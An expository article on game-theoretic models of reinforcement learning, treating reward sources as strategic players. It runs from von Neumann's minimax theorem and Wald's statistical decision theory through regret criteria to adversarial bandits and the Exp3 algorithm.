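# Reward sources as strategic players: game models of reinforcement learning

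## The learner, the reward source and the game between them

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a decision-maker can improve by acting and receiving rewards, without being told which action was right. The decision-maker (the learner) may be a computer program, an animal or a person. Most of the theory treats rewards as part of the learner's surroundings, produced from its actions by a fixed, perhaps random, rule that stays the same whatever the learner does. A smaller body of work, which descends from Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, drops that assumption and treats the provider of the rewards as a player in a game, who may be hostile, self-interested or helpful. The question of who provides the rewards also arises in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) surveys methods that include training language models on human feedback, where the rewards derive from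 people's judgements.

### Learning from rewards

The standard description of the learning loop comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. It divides the world into the agent (the learner) and the environment (everything else). At each time step *t*, the learner receives a description of its situation, the state *S*ₜ, and picks an action *A*ₜ. One step later, it receives a number, the reward *R*ₜ₊₁, and enters a new state *S*ₜ₊₁. A run therefore produces the record *S*₀, *A*₀, *R*₁, *S*₁, *A*₁, *R*₂, .... The learner adjusts its choices as this record grows and aims for a large total reward over the long run, which can mean passing up a large reward now.

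The bandit problem is a reinforcement learning problem without states, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines, called arms, and must decide which to play with each coin. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and each coin is a patient. The learner sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. If the first patient recovers on one drug and the second patient fails to recover on another, a doctor who sticks with the first drug may never find out that the second was better. So the learner has to divide its turns between the arm that looks best (exploitation) and arms it knows too little about (exploration). In the simplest version, each arm has a fixed payoff distribution, unknown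 to the learner, and every pull is an independent draw from it.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, restores the states. Its dynamics are a function *p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*), the probability of landing in state *s*′ with reward *r* after taking action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The textbook's example is a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) recharge. The robot earns 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Searching on a low battery may bring in cans now but lead to a rescue soon after. The usual objective handles such trade-offs by adding up future rewards with weights that shrink over time, *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

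The learner looks for a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Every MDP has an optimal policy that assigns a single action to each state, without randomness, but this is no longer true when a player chooses the rewards.

Accounts differ on whether rewards belong to the learner or to its environment. Sutton and Barto grant that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they still count the computation as external, because it defines the learner's task and so must be something the learner cannot change at will. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, instead has the learner compute its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. The choice matters little for a single learner in a fixed world, but it matters a good deal in a game model, because a source that can make moves against the learner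 must be separate from it.

Sutton and Barto's advice to designers already hints at a second party besides the learner. They warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Someone chose that reward for a purpose, but the MDP contains only the resulting function *p*. It leaves out the designer and what the designer would do after seeing the program play.

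### From environment to player

A game-theoretic model specifies the players, the strategies open to each, the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies, the order of moves, and what each player knows when it moves. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation that could arise. A learning algorithm is therefore a strategy, because it specifies what to do after any history of actions and rewards. Here, "feedback game" means a game in which one player's moves set the rewards or feedback from which another learns.

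Five questions describe the reward source in such a game.

1. *What does it choose?* In a bandit problem it may set one number per arm per round. In an MDP it may pick the whole reward function at a stroke. Or it may send only a report, such as a rating or a vote, which the learner then has to interpret.
2. *When does it choose?* *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes an adversary that fixes every round's reward distributions before play starts. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version the adversary picks each round's rewards at the same moment as the learner picks its arm.
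3. *What does it see?* An oblivious source sees nothing of the learner's play. An adaptive source may react to past actions, perhaps only to the last few. *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2017) gives a case where a memory of one round is enough to do damage: the source pays zero whenever the learner switches arms.
4. *What does it want?* It may want nothing, or the learner's failure, or the learner's success, or something of its own.
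5. *What limits it?* Bandit theory usually confines each reward to the range from 0 to 1. The limits matter enough that *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports a classification of bandit problems built entirely on the constraints that bind the adversary.

The answer to the fourth question determines the kind of source. An *indifferent* source has no preferences about what happens to the learner. The usual example is a fair slot machine with a fixed reward distribution. An *adversarial* source wants the learner's reward to be as low as possible. A *self-interested* source has its own payoff, which may rise or fall as the learner's rises, depending on the situation. A *friendly* source wants the learner to do well.

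These definitions are not always used strictly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi illustrate adversarial rewards with a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine on every round, possibly with malice. They remark that the owner would still not set all payouts to zero, because then nobody would come. Such an owner is, strictly speaking, self-interested, because he wants the gamblers' money and needs them to come back.

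If a friendly source's only objective were to give large rewards, and nothing limited it, it would give the maximum reward for every action and the learner would learn nothing. Its objective must therefore be something that the rewards only indicate, such as whether the learner ends up with a good policy. The learner would also learn nothing from an unlimited adversary, which would give zero reward every time.

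The term "adversary" can also mislead. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use it for whatever mechanism sets the gains. *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit* describes a "stochastic adversary" that draws each arm's gains independently from an unchanging distribution, which makes it an indifferent source in the terms used here. A guarantee against every adversary holds for every sequence of rewards the rules allow, whether or not the source is malicious.

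### Two boxes

A small game shows what changes when the source has a stake. The source must hide a prize in one of two boxes. The prize is worth 2 in box A and 1 in box B. The learner opens one box without knowing where the prize is and keeps whatever is inside. The source loses what the learner gains, so the game is zero-sum. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) presents the same game as a bet on which hand holds the gold coins.

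| Learner's reward | Prize in A | Prize in B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner opens A | 2 | 0 |
| Learner opens B | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that the learner always opens the same box, either A or B. The source then uses the other box and the learner gets nothing, so no fixed choice guarantees the learner a reward.

Now suppose the learner uses a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, and opens A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected reward is 2*p* if the prize is in A and 1 − *p* if the prize is in B. The guarantee is the smaller of the two. Raising *p* increases the first and decreases the second, so the guarantee is largest when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/3 and an expected reward of 2/3. Opening A and B with equal probability would guarantee only 1/2.

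The source can use the same kind of calculation to limit what the learner gets. If it puts the prize in A with probability *q*, a learner who opens A expects 2*q* and a learner who opens B expects 1 − *q*. The source wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which again happens at *q* = 1/3, where both equal 2/3. The learner can therefore secure 2/3 on average, and the source can stop it from getting more, so 2/3 is the value of the game. Karlin and Peres add that a hider who is free to stay out would need a payment of at least 2/3 to take part.

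The learner opens the richer box, A, only one time in three. The prize there is worth twice as much, so even a modest chance of discovery gives the source a substantial expected loss from hiding it in A. Each player's probabilities leave the other with nothing to exploit. With *p* = 1/3, the learner's expected reward is (1/3)(2*q*) + (2/3)(1 − *q*) = 2/3 for every *q*, so the source cannot change that reward by choosing a different *q*.

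A learner that follows a deterministic rule can end up with nothing, however many rounds it plays. The rule might be to alternate between the boxes, or to open whichever has paid more so far. A source that knows the rule can work out which box the learner will open next and put the reward in the other one. After a thousand rounds the learner has nothing, whereas the one-third mixture would have earned about 667 on average. The source doesn't need to watch the learner play, because, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, an adversary facing a deterministic player can simulate the whole game in advance and write down a bad sequence at the start. A source that does not know the rule would have to guess, and the learner might then do quite well, but it would have no guarantee. A learner that uses the mixture can announce that it will open A with probability one-third and lose nothing, as long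 as the source commits to a box before the result of the random draw is known.

### The minimax theorem

This last point holds far beyond two boxes. Write the rewards as a matrix *M*, with a row for each action of the learner and a column for each action of the source, and let *x* and *y* be their mixed strategies. The learner's expected reward is then *x*ᵀ*My*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value *V* such that

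max over *x* of min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*My* = *V* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*My*.

On the left the learner commits to its probabilities first and the source replies; on the right the order is reversed. The order matters if the players may not randomise. In the two-box game, a learner who has to show its choice first is sure of only 0, while a source who has to show its choice first can hold the learner to 1 but no lower. With mixed strategies, both values become 2/3. The minimax rule is to choose the strategy whose worst case is least bad, and by the theorem neither player who follows it loses anything if the other knows its probabilities.

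The easy half of the proof is that the left side is never larger than the right, because a player who moves second, knowing the other's mixture, can do at least as well as one who moves first. The two-box game illustrates the other half. Each of the source's mixtures can be plotted as a point (*u*, *v*), where *u* is the learner's expected reward from opening A and *v* is its expected reward from opening B. As *q* runs from 0 to 1, the point (2*q*, 1 − *q*) moves along a straight segment from (0, 1) to (2, 0). The source's best point is (2/3, 2/3), and no point on the segment has both coordinates below 2/3.

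The region where *u* and *v* are both below 2/3 therefore does not meet the segment. Both sets are convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not meet. Here the separating line is *u*/3 + 2*v*/3 = 2/3. Its coefficients, 1/3 and 2/3, are the learner's optimal probabilities, and because no point of the segment lies below the line, that mixture earns at least 2/3 whatever the source does. Karlin and Peres use the same tool, the separating hyperplane theorem, in their general proof, with one coordinate for each of the learner's actions. The restriction to finitely many actions matters because some zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies have no value.

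### Markov games and moves by nature

Two other models are similar enough to feedback games to be confused with them. One is the Markov game, which Littman brought into reinforcement learning in 1994. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* objected that an MDP can include other agents only as fixed parts of the environment. In a Markov game, each agent has its own set of actions, and the next state and the rewards depend on what all the agents do. The two-player zero-sum case has one reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *o*), where *o* is the opponent's action. The learner tries to maximize the total reward and the opponent tries to minimize it.

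Littman's test case was a simplified soccer match on a four-by-five grid. The opponent can block the way or take the ball, but it can't change the reward for a goal, which is fixed at one point. A reward source in a feedback game, by contrast, decides what an action is worth. This distinction isn't mathematical, since the two-box game also has a fixed table of prizes and could be called a Markov game with a single state. It is a feedback game because the source's move only sets the rewards for the learner's two actions, to either (2, 0) or (0, 1).

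An opponent can learn to exploit a predictable policy. Littman trained soccer players with standard Q-learning, which looks for a deterministic policy, and with his own variant, minimax-Q, which computes a mixed strategy for each state. He then froze each trained policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The two Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, while the two minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%. In theory the minimax-Q policies should have broken even, and Littman attributed the shortfall to training that had not yet converged. One of the Q-learning policies had won 76.3% of its games against a hand-built opponent, so doing well against one opponent did not mean it could withstand another trained to beat it.

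The other lookalike is the "move by nature", a step that chance decides, such as the deal in poker. Game theorists assign this step to an extra player who has no interest in the outcome. Suppose a weighted coin determines where the prize is hidden, with probability *q* that it is in A. A learner who knows *q* has no reason to randomise and should open A every time if *q* is above 1/3 and B every time if it is below. A learner who does not know *q* can estimate it by keeping count, because the coin's past results are a reliable guide to its future ones. Counts are much less useful against a strategic source, which could leave the prize in A until the learner has settled there and then move it. An indifferent source in a bandit problem is a move by nature, repeated every round. The "Nature" of Wald's theory has no wishes either, but it has no known probabilities, and minimax analysis treats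 its choice as though it were hostile.

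## Nature as a player in statistical decision theory

The idea of treating Nature as an opponent comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University. As Wald recounts in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistical theory of the 1930s dealt almost entirely with testing hypotheses and estimating unknown quantities, and assumed that all the data came from one round of observation planned in advance. His 1939 paper allowed for any set of possible decisions and set out the concepts of loss and risk. He recognised the connection with von Neumann's games in a 1945 paper, and the 1950 book bases the whole theory on it.

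### From data to risk

Suppose a factory delivers a large lot of goods in which an unknown proportion *p* is defective. Checking every item would cost too much, so an inspector draws a sample and then accepts or rejects the lot. Wald uses this example to introduce the parts of a decision problem. The *state* is what the inspector does not know, here *p*. In general, it is the true probability distribution *F* of the observations, and the statistician knows only that *F* belongs to some class Ω. A *decision rule* δ specifies what to observe, when to stop and what to decide for any possible data. The *loss* is the cost of a decision in a given state, such as the cost of accepting a mostly defective lot. The *risk* *r*(*F*, δ) is the expected loss plus the expected cost of observation when the state is *F* and the statistician follows δ.

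A rule therefore has a curve of risks, one for each state, and two curves are easy to compare only if one lies below the other. Wald calls a rule uniformly better than another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule is admissible if no other rule is uniformly better. In one of his examples, the statistician makes nine draws from a normal distribution and has to decide whether its mean is below zero. Using the average of the draws is uniformly better than using their median, so the statistician can rule out using the median without knowing anything about the true mean. But the curves of sensible rules often cross, and then the statistician needs a way to weigh one state against another.

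One way to choose a decision rule is to average each rule's risk over the states, weighted by a prior distribution ξ. The *Bayes rule* for ξ has the lowest average risk *r*(ξ, δ). Wald thought that in many problems nobody can assume such a distribution exists, and that where it does exist, the statistician usually doesn't know it. The *minimax rule*, which has the lowest maximum risk, needs no prior.

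Risk can serve as the payoff of a game because it depends on two choices, and the statistician makes only one of them. Wald assigns the other, the choice of *F*, to Nature, whose payoff in this zero-sum game is the risk. A prior is then a mixed strategy for Nature, and a Bayes rule is the statistician's best reply to it. Nature's minimax strategy is the *least favourable prior*, against which the best reply has the highest average risk. Under fairly weak conditions the minimax rule is a Bayes rule for this prior, so a statistician who uses the minimax rule to avoid assuming a prior still acts as if he had assumed the least favourable one.

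Because *p* can be any number from 0 to 1, Nature has infinitely many strategies, and von Neumann's minimax theorem does not cover the game. Wald gives an example of a game without a value, in which each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. A player who has to reveal its strategy first, even a mixed one, is almost certain to lose. Much of Wald's theory consists of conditions that exclude such cases, and an earlier paper of his, also called *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax rules exist under rather weak conditions. In the encyclopedia entry *Statistical game*, Lyapunov credits Wald with the first systematic treatment of statistical problems as games and lists David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick's textbook, *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions*, alongside Wald's book. Lyapunov also notes that this treatment helps in practice, because it is sometimes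 easier to find Nature's best strategy first and work back to the statistician's.

### An estimate from sixteen items

Suppose the inspector wants to estimate *p*. He draws 16 items from a lot so large that each is defective with probability *p*, independently of the others, and finds *X* defectives. The loss is the squared error, (estimate − *p*)², and we can ignore the cost of sampling because it is the same for every rule. The usual estimate is the observed proportion, *X*/16. It is right on average, so its risk is its variance, *p*(1 − *p*)/16. This is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/64, or about 0.0156.

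In *Minimax estimation*, Hoff (2013) finds the minimax estimator by looking for a Bayes rule whose risk is the same in every state. He starts with the beta distributions, a convenient family of priors on the interval from 0 to 1. For a sample of *n* items and a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the Bayes estimate is (*X* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), as though the inspector had already seen *a* defective items and *b* good ones. Its risk is constant when *a* = *b* = √*n*/2. For *n* = 16, *a* = *b* = 2 and the estimator is (*X* + 2)/20.

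The variance of (*X* + 2)/20 is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/400, or 0.04*p*(1 − *p*). The estimator's expected value is (16*p* + 2)/20, which differs from *p* by (1 − 2*p*)/10, and the square of this bias is 0.01 − 0.04*p*(1 − *p*). The risk is the sum of the variance and the squared bias, in which the terms in *p* cancel, so it is 0.01 for every *p*.

No estimator has a maximum risk below 0.01. An estimator's maximum risk is at least its average risk under the Beta(2, 2) prior, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. That average is at least 0.01, because (*X* + 2)/20 is the Bayes rule for this prior and so has the lowest average risk, which is 0.01. Beta(2, 2) is also a least favourable prior. Under any other prior, the statistician could still use (*X* + 2)/20 and have an average risk of 0.01, so the Bayes rule for that prior has an average risk of at most 0.01.

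Beta(2, 2) is a broad hump centred on one-half. Nature would do worse by setting *p* = 1/2 every time, even though *X*/16 has its greatest risk there, because a statistician who knew this would ignore the data, answer 1/2 and have no risk. A uniform prior is also worse for Nature than Beta(2, 2), because its Bayes rule, (*X* + 1)/18, has an average risk of 1/108, or about 0.0093. Unlike the learner in the two-box game, the statistician does not need to randomise. Hodges and Lehmann (1950) showed in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* that rules without randomisation are enough whenever the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is.

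| True *p* | Risk of *X*/16 | Risk of (*X* + 2)/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0100 |

The observed proportion, *X*/16, has lower risk than the minimax estimator whenever *p* is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Presumably few factories ship lots in which a fifth or more of the goods are defective, so an inspector would nearly always do better with *X*/16. The minimax estimator reports 10% defective even when the sample contains no defectives.

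The case for the minimax estimator gets even weaker as *n* grows, because, as Hoff notes, the range of *p* in which it beats the observed proportion shrinks. At *n* = 10,000 the range is about 0.43 to 0.57, and the estimator's worst-case risk is only 2% lower than that of the observed proportion. Which estimator is minimax also depends heavily on the loss. Dividing the squared error by *p*(1 − *p*), which gives errors more weight when *p* is close to 0 or 1, makes the observed proportion itself minimax.

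### The case for an imagined opponent

Wald's case for the minimax rule amounts to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The risk depends on the rule and the state, and the statistician controls only the rule.
2. The statistician knows which states are possible but has no probabilities for them.
3. All that matters about a rule is its risk in each state.
4. Someone in this position should judge a rule by its maximum risk, which is the lowest figure that the risk is sure not to exceed.

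The statistician should therefore choose the minimax rule, which is also the right choice against an opponent who wants the risk to be high.

None of the premises is about what Nature wants. Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. He claimed only that, since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. The objection that Nature has no motive therefore does not contradict the argument, but it does mean that one reason for using the minimax rule in real games is missing here. As Luce and Raiffa (1957) explain in their textbook *Games and Decisions*, a minimax strategy against a real opponent provides a guarantee and is also the best reply to the opponent's own minimax strategy, which a sensible opponent will probably use. Against "a diabolical Miss Nature", as they call her, only the guarantee remains, since the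 factory has no reason to produce defectives according to Beta(2, 2).

The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, which Luce and Raiffa test with a small table. The rows are acts, the columns are states and the entries are gains, so the cautious rule is now *maximin*, which means choosing the act with the highest minimum gain.

| Gain | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 | 100 |
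| Act B | 1 | 1 |

Maximin selects B, and would even if the 1 were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million. Luce and Raiffa report that critics accept B against a conscious adversary, who would bring about state 1, but think A is obviously better when nobody is choosing the state. Most people would probably agree, but A has the higher expected gain only if the probability of state 2 is above 1%, and the second premise rules out judging that it is. The example may therefore show mainly that people are seldom as ignorant as the second premise requires. The inspector certainly isn't, since he has seen other lots.

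Wald also had a defence that does not depend on any attitude to Nature. He pointed out that game theory yields results about admissible rules even for someone who rejects the minimax rule. The main result is that, under general conditions, any rule that is neither a Bayes rule nor a limit of Bayes rules is uniformly worse than some rule that is one or the other.

Let δ₀ be a rule that is not Bayes for any prior. With finitely many states, there is a short proof that some Bayes rule has lower risk than δ₀ in every state, and it uses the opponent only as a device. In a new game, Nature picks the state *F* and the statistician picks a rule δ to minimize *r*(*F*, δ) − *r*(*F*, δ₀), the excess of δ's risk over that of δ₀. Picking δ₀ makes this excess zero, so the value *v* of the game is at most zero. Let δ\* be the statistician's minimax rule and ξ Nature's minimax strategy, assuming that both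 exist. Then δ\* is a best reply to ξ, and since the subtracted term does not depend on δ, δ\* is also the Bayes rule for ξ in the original problem. If *v* were zero, δ₀ would also be a best reply to ξ and therefore a Bayes rule, contrary to assumption. So *v* is negative, and δ\* has lower risk than δ₀ in every state.

### Regret and other rivals

Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, kept the worst case but applied it to a different quantity. His criterion compares each act with the best act for the same state and calls the shortfall *regret*. In the table of A and B, act A has a regret of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while B has 0 and 99. The maximum regret is 1 for A and 99 for B, so the *minimax regret* rule picks A. (If randomising is allowed, it picks A with probability 0.99.)

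Luce and Raiffa give an argument for minimax regret. Suppose someone promises the decision-maker a bonus of 10 if state 1 is true, whichever act they choose. The bonus is no reason to prefer one act to the other, but it raises the minimum of A to 10 and leaves the minimum of B at 1, so maximin switches from B to A. Regrets stay the same because the bonus raises every entry in its column equally.

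Luce and Raiffa quote three objections to minimax regret by the statistician Herman Chernoff. The first is that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret. The second is that, under this rule, a very small advantage in one state can outweigh a considerable advantage in another. The third, which he took most seriously, is that the rule's choice can depend on an act it does not choose.

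| Gain | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act C | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Act D | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Act E | 5 | 2 | 10 |

If only D and E are available, their maximum regrets are 6 and 8, so the rule picks D. Adding C, which has a maximum regret of 9, raises D's to 10 and leaves E's at 8, so the rule now picks E.

Luce and Raiffa discuss two more rules. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, with a weight that reflects the decision-maker's pessimism. The much older *principle of insufficient reason* treats all the states as equally likely and picks the act with the highest average. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how the states are listed. If the listed states are "the organism stays still" and "the organism moves", moving has probability 1/2, but splitting the second state into "moves left" and "moves right"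 raises that probability to 2/3.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum, studied which general axioms each of these criteria satisfies. Three of the axioms correspond to the complaints already described. Under *column linearity*, a bonus attached to one state does not change the ranking of acts. Under *row adjunction*, a new act does not change the ranking of the old ones. Under *column duplication*, listing the same state twice makes no difference.

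| Rule | Column linearity | Row adjunction | Column duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | no | yes | yes |
| Hurwicz | no | yes | yes |
| Minimax regret | yes | no | yes |
| Insufficient reason | yes | yes | no |

No reasonable rule satisfies all three. Consider two acts that pay (3, 0) and (1, 2) in two states. If the labels of the states do not matter, (3, 0) is as good as (0, 3), and row adjunction lets us compare (0, 3) with (1, 2) instead. Column linearity lets us subtract 2 from the second column, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in their labels, so the original acts are equally good. The same reasoning makes any two acts with the same total equally good. But if the first state is listed twice, the acts become (3, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2), which are as good as a certain 2 and a certain 4/3. The first act is now better, which violates column duplication. Combining decision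 rules does not solve the problem either. Luce and Raiffa give a table of three acts that a majority vote among maximin, Hurwicz's rule and insufficient reason ranks in a cycle.

In the early 1950s, Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good discussed a compromise that instead relaxes the assumption of complete ignorance. This *gamma-minimax* rule starts with a set Γ of priors that the statistician considers possible and minimises the highest average risk over that set. It is the Bayes rule if Γ contains a single prior and Wald's minimax rule if Γ contains every prior. In the table of A and B, someone who assumes only that state 2 has a probability of at least 2% can expect at least 2 from A, which is more than the certain 1 from B. An inspector whose records show no lot with more than a fifth defective can leave Beta(2, 2) out of Γ. For problems like his, this rule seems better than full pessimism or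 a single prior, though he still has to decide which priors belong in Γ.

Partial knowledge of the prior can be almost as good as full knowledge. Joshi (1975), in *On the Minimax Estimation of a Random Probability*, considered a statistician who sees *N* trials and knows only the first *N* moments of the prior (the averages of *p*, *p*², up to *p*ᴺ). Hoff points out that the Bayes estimate depends on *N* + 1 moments, so this statistician lacks one of them. Joshi proved Robbins's conjecture that the ratio of the Bayes risk to the minimax risk approaches 1 as *N* grows.

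### From statistician to learner

Wald's decision problem is already close to a bandit problem. Wald lets the statistician collect data in stages and choose what to observe next based on earlier results. He also describes a field trial of *m* crop varieties on *m*² plots, with *m*³ possible yields, one for each variety on each plot. The experimenter can observe only *m*² of them because each plot takes one variety. Similarly, a bandit learner observes only the reward of the arm it chooses. Wald's cost of observation may depend on the values observed, so it can include the reward a learner gives up by trying a poor arm.

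The table below adds a column for learning to Wald's correspondence between games and statistics. A *reward law* is the rule, unknown to the learner, that produces every arm's rewards.

| Zero-sum game | Statistical decision | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Nature | Reward source |
| Player | Statistician | Learner |
| Opponent's pure strategy | State *F* | Reward law |
| Player's strategy | Decision rule δ | Learning algorithm |
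| Payoff to the opponent | Risk *r*(*F*, δ) | Expected regret |
| Opponent's mixed strategy | Prior | Prior over reward laws |
| Best reply to a mixed strategy | Bayes rule | Algorithm with the lowest average regret under that prior |
| Opponent's minimax strategy | Least favourable prior | Prior that makes the lowest achievable average regret largest |
| Player's minimax strategy | Minimax rule | Algorithm with the lowest worst-case regret |

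Risk is defined as regret rather than lost reward for the same reason that favoured Savage's rule over maximin. Under one possible reward law, no arm ever gives a reward, so all algorithms would tie if they were judged by their total reward in the worst case. Regret is the difference between what the best arm would have earned under the same law and what the algorithm earned, so this law gives every algorithm zero regret and no longer determines the worst case.

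Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner doesn't know which is which. An algorithm that always pulls the left arm has no regret if that arm is better, but an expected regret of 200 over a thousand rounds if it is worse. An algorithm that samples both arms and gradually shifts to the better one has some regret in either case, but its worst-case regret can be far lower.

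The translation works as long as the source moves only once. Wald's Nature chooses *F* before any data arrive, and the statistician cannot change it. *F* can still be a distribution over an infinite sequence of observations, which need not be independent or identically distributed. An oblivious source therefore fits the theory, with its complete list of rewards as the state.

An adaptive source can change its rewards in response to the player's earlier choices, whereas inspecting one item in a lot does not make the next one defective. A casino, for example, can lower the payout of whichever machine a gambler comes to favour. The total that one machine offered over all the rounds can then differ from what it would have paid if he had played it from the start.

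## Rewards chosen round by round by an adversary

In Wald's model, Nature chooses only once, but the owner of a rigged casino can change the payouts every round. Game theorists began studying this situation in the 1950s as the problem of repeatedly playing one game without assuming anything about the opponent.

### Repeated play against an arbitrary opponent

James Hannan's 1957 paper *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play* took its standard of success from Wald's theory. Suppose the source hid the prize in A in 400 of 1,000 rounds of the two-box game. These frequencies work like a prior that gives A a probability of 0.4, and the best reply is to open A every time, which would have earned 800. Hannan showed that a player who does not know the frequencies in advance can still earn nearly this much, whatever the order of the opponent's moves. The player has to randomise, and its average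 shortfall per round then goes to zero as play continues. Game theorists call such a player Hannan-consistent.

Learning theorists call the shortfall *regret*. If *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the reward that the source sets for arm *i* in round *t*, and the learner chooses arm *I*ₜ, its regret after *T* rounds is

max over *i* of Σₜ *x*ᵢ(*t*) − Σₜ *x*_{*I*ₜ}(*t*).

This is Savage's regret with the whole list of rewards as the state and "always play arm *i*" as the alternative acts.

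David Blackwell reached Hannan's result through his approachability theorem of 1956, which extends the minimax theorem to games whose payoffs are vectors. A player can *approach* a set of vectors if it can bring its average payoff as close to the set as it likes, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that a player can approach a closed convex set exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. In the learning problem, the payoff vector contains one regret for each arm, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. The condition holds because a learner who knew the source's mixed strategy could play the best arm against it and expect no regret.

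A simple way to reach the target is to play each arm with probability proportional to its regret so far, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, any choice of arm works. With probabilities *p*ᵢ, the regret for arm *i* changes on average by *x*ᵢ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. Weighted by *p*ᵢ, these changes add up to zero, so the average step is perpendicular to the direction away from the target. By Pythagoras's theorem, the expected squared distance from the target grows by at most *K* per round for *K* arms with rewards between 0 and 1. The expected regret after *T* rounds is therefore at most √(*KT*), or about 45 for two arms and 1,000 rounds.

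Hannan's player and this rule both need to know what rewards the other arms would have given. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* (1997), Monderer and Tennenholtz examined how much this knowledge matters. Their agent plays against a Nature whose state may change arbitrarily, and it starts with no prior and no knowledge of its own reward function. They measure its success in each round by the ratio between its reward and the best reward available in that state. If the agent observes each state after acting, a randomised policy can achieve the best guaranteed ratio in almost every round, but no deterministic policy can. If it sees only its own rewards, no policy can.

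A deterministic policy is enough if the agent wants only the best reward that some single action guarantees. The agent can always pick the action whose worst reward so far is highest, treating untried actions as if they had given the maximum reward. With finitely many possible rewards, the chosen action can give less than its previous worst only finitely often. But this target is low, since it is zero in the two-box game.

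### The rigged casino

A gambler never learns what the machines he didn't play would have paid, so he cannot calculate his regret. Alfredo Baños (1968) and Nimrod Megiddo (1980) studied players who see only their own payoffs, and found strategies that succeed in the long run. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) describes these strategies as extremely inefficient, recasts the problem as a bandit problem, and gives a fast algorithm for it.

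The game lasts *T* rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The source knows the learner's algorithm and has unlimited computing power, but it cannot foresee the learner's random draws. The practical example is a computer that sends data packets through a network and learns the delay only on the route it used. The delays are modeled as an adversary's choices because they depend on other traffic in ways that no fixed probability distribution describes, even though nobody is trying to slow the packets down.

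The best fixed arm is a reasonable standard for judging a learner, because its total reward is high only if one arm was good much of the time, which a learner has some chance of noticing. Total reward alone cannot be the standard, since all learners tie when every reward is 0. Comparing the learner with the best *sequence* of arms would be too demanding. If the source gives a reward of 1 to one randomly chosen arm each round and 0 to the others, the best sequence has a total reward of *T*, while every learner's expected total is *T*/*K*.

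Even by this standard, every deterministic learner can do badly, as in the two-box game. If the source always sets the reward of the learner's next arm to 0 and all the others to 1, the learner earns nothing. The arms' combined total grows by *K* − 1 each round, so the best arm's total is at least the average, (1 − 1/*K*)*T*. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, the regret is at least 90,000. The regret can still be large if the source rewards only one arm per round. In a construction by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, that is arm 2 when the learner is about to choose arm 1, and arm 1 otherwise. The learner again earns nothing, and one of these two arms has a reward of 1 in at least half the rounds, so the regret is at least *T*/2.

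### How Exp3 works

The algorithm in *Gambling in a rigged casino* is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a slightly simpler version that repeats three steps and works with losses, where an arm's loss ℓᵢ is 1 minus its reward.

1. Draw an arm *I* from the current probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_K, which are equal at the start, and observe its loss.
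2. Estimate the loss of every arm. The estimate is ℓ_I/*p*_I for the arm drawn and 0 for all the others.
3. Add these estimates to a running total *L̂*ᵢ for each arm, and make each arm's next probability proportional to exp(−η*L̂*ᵢ), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

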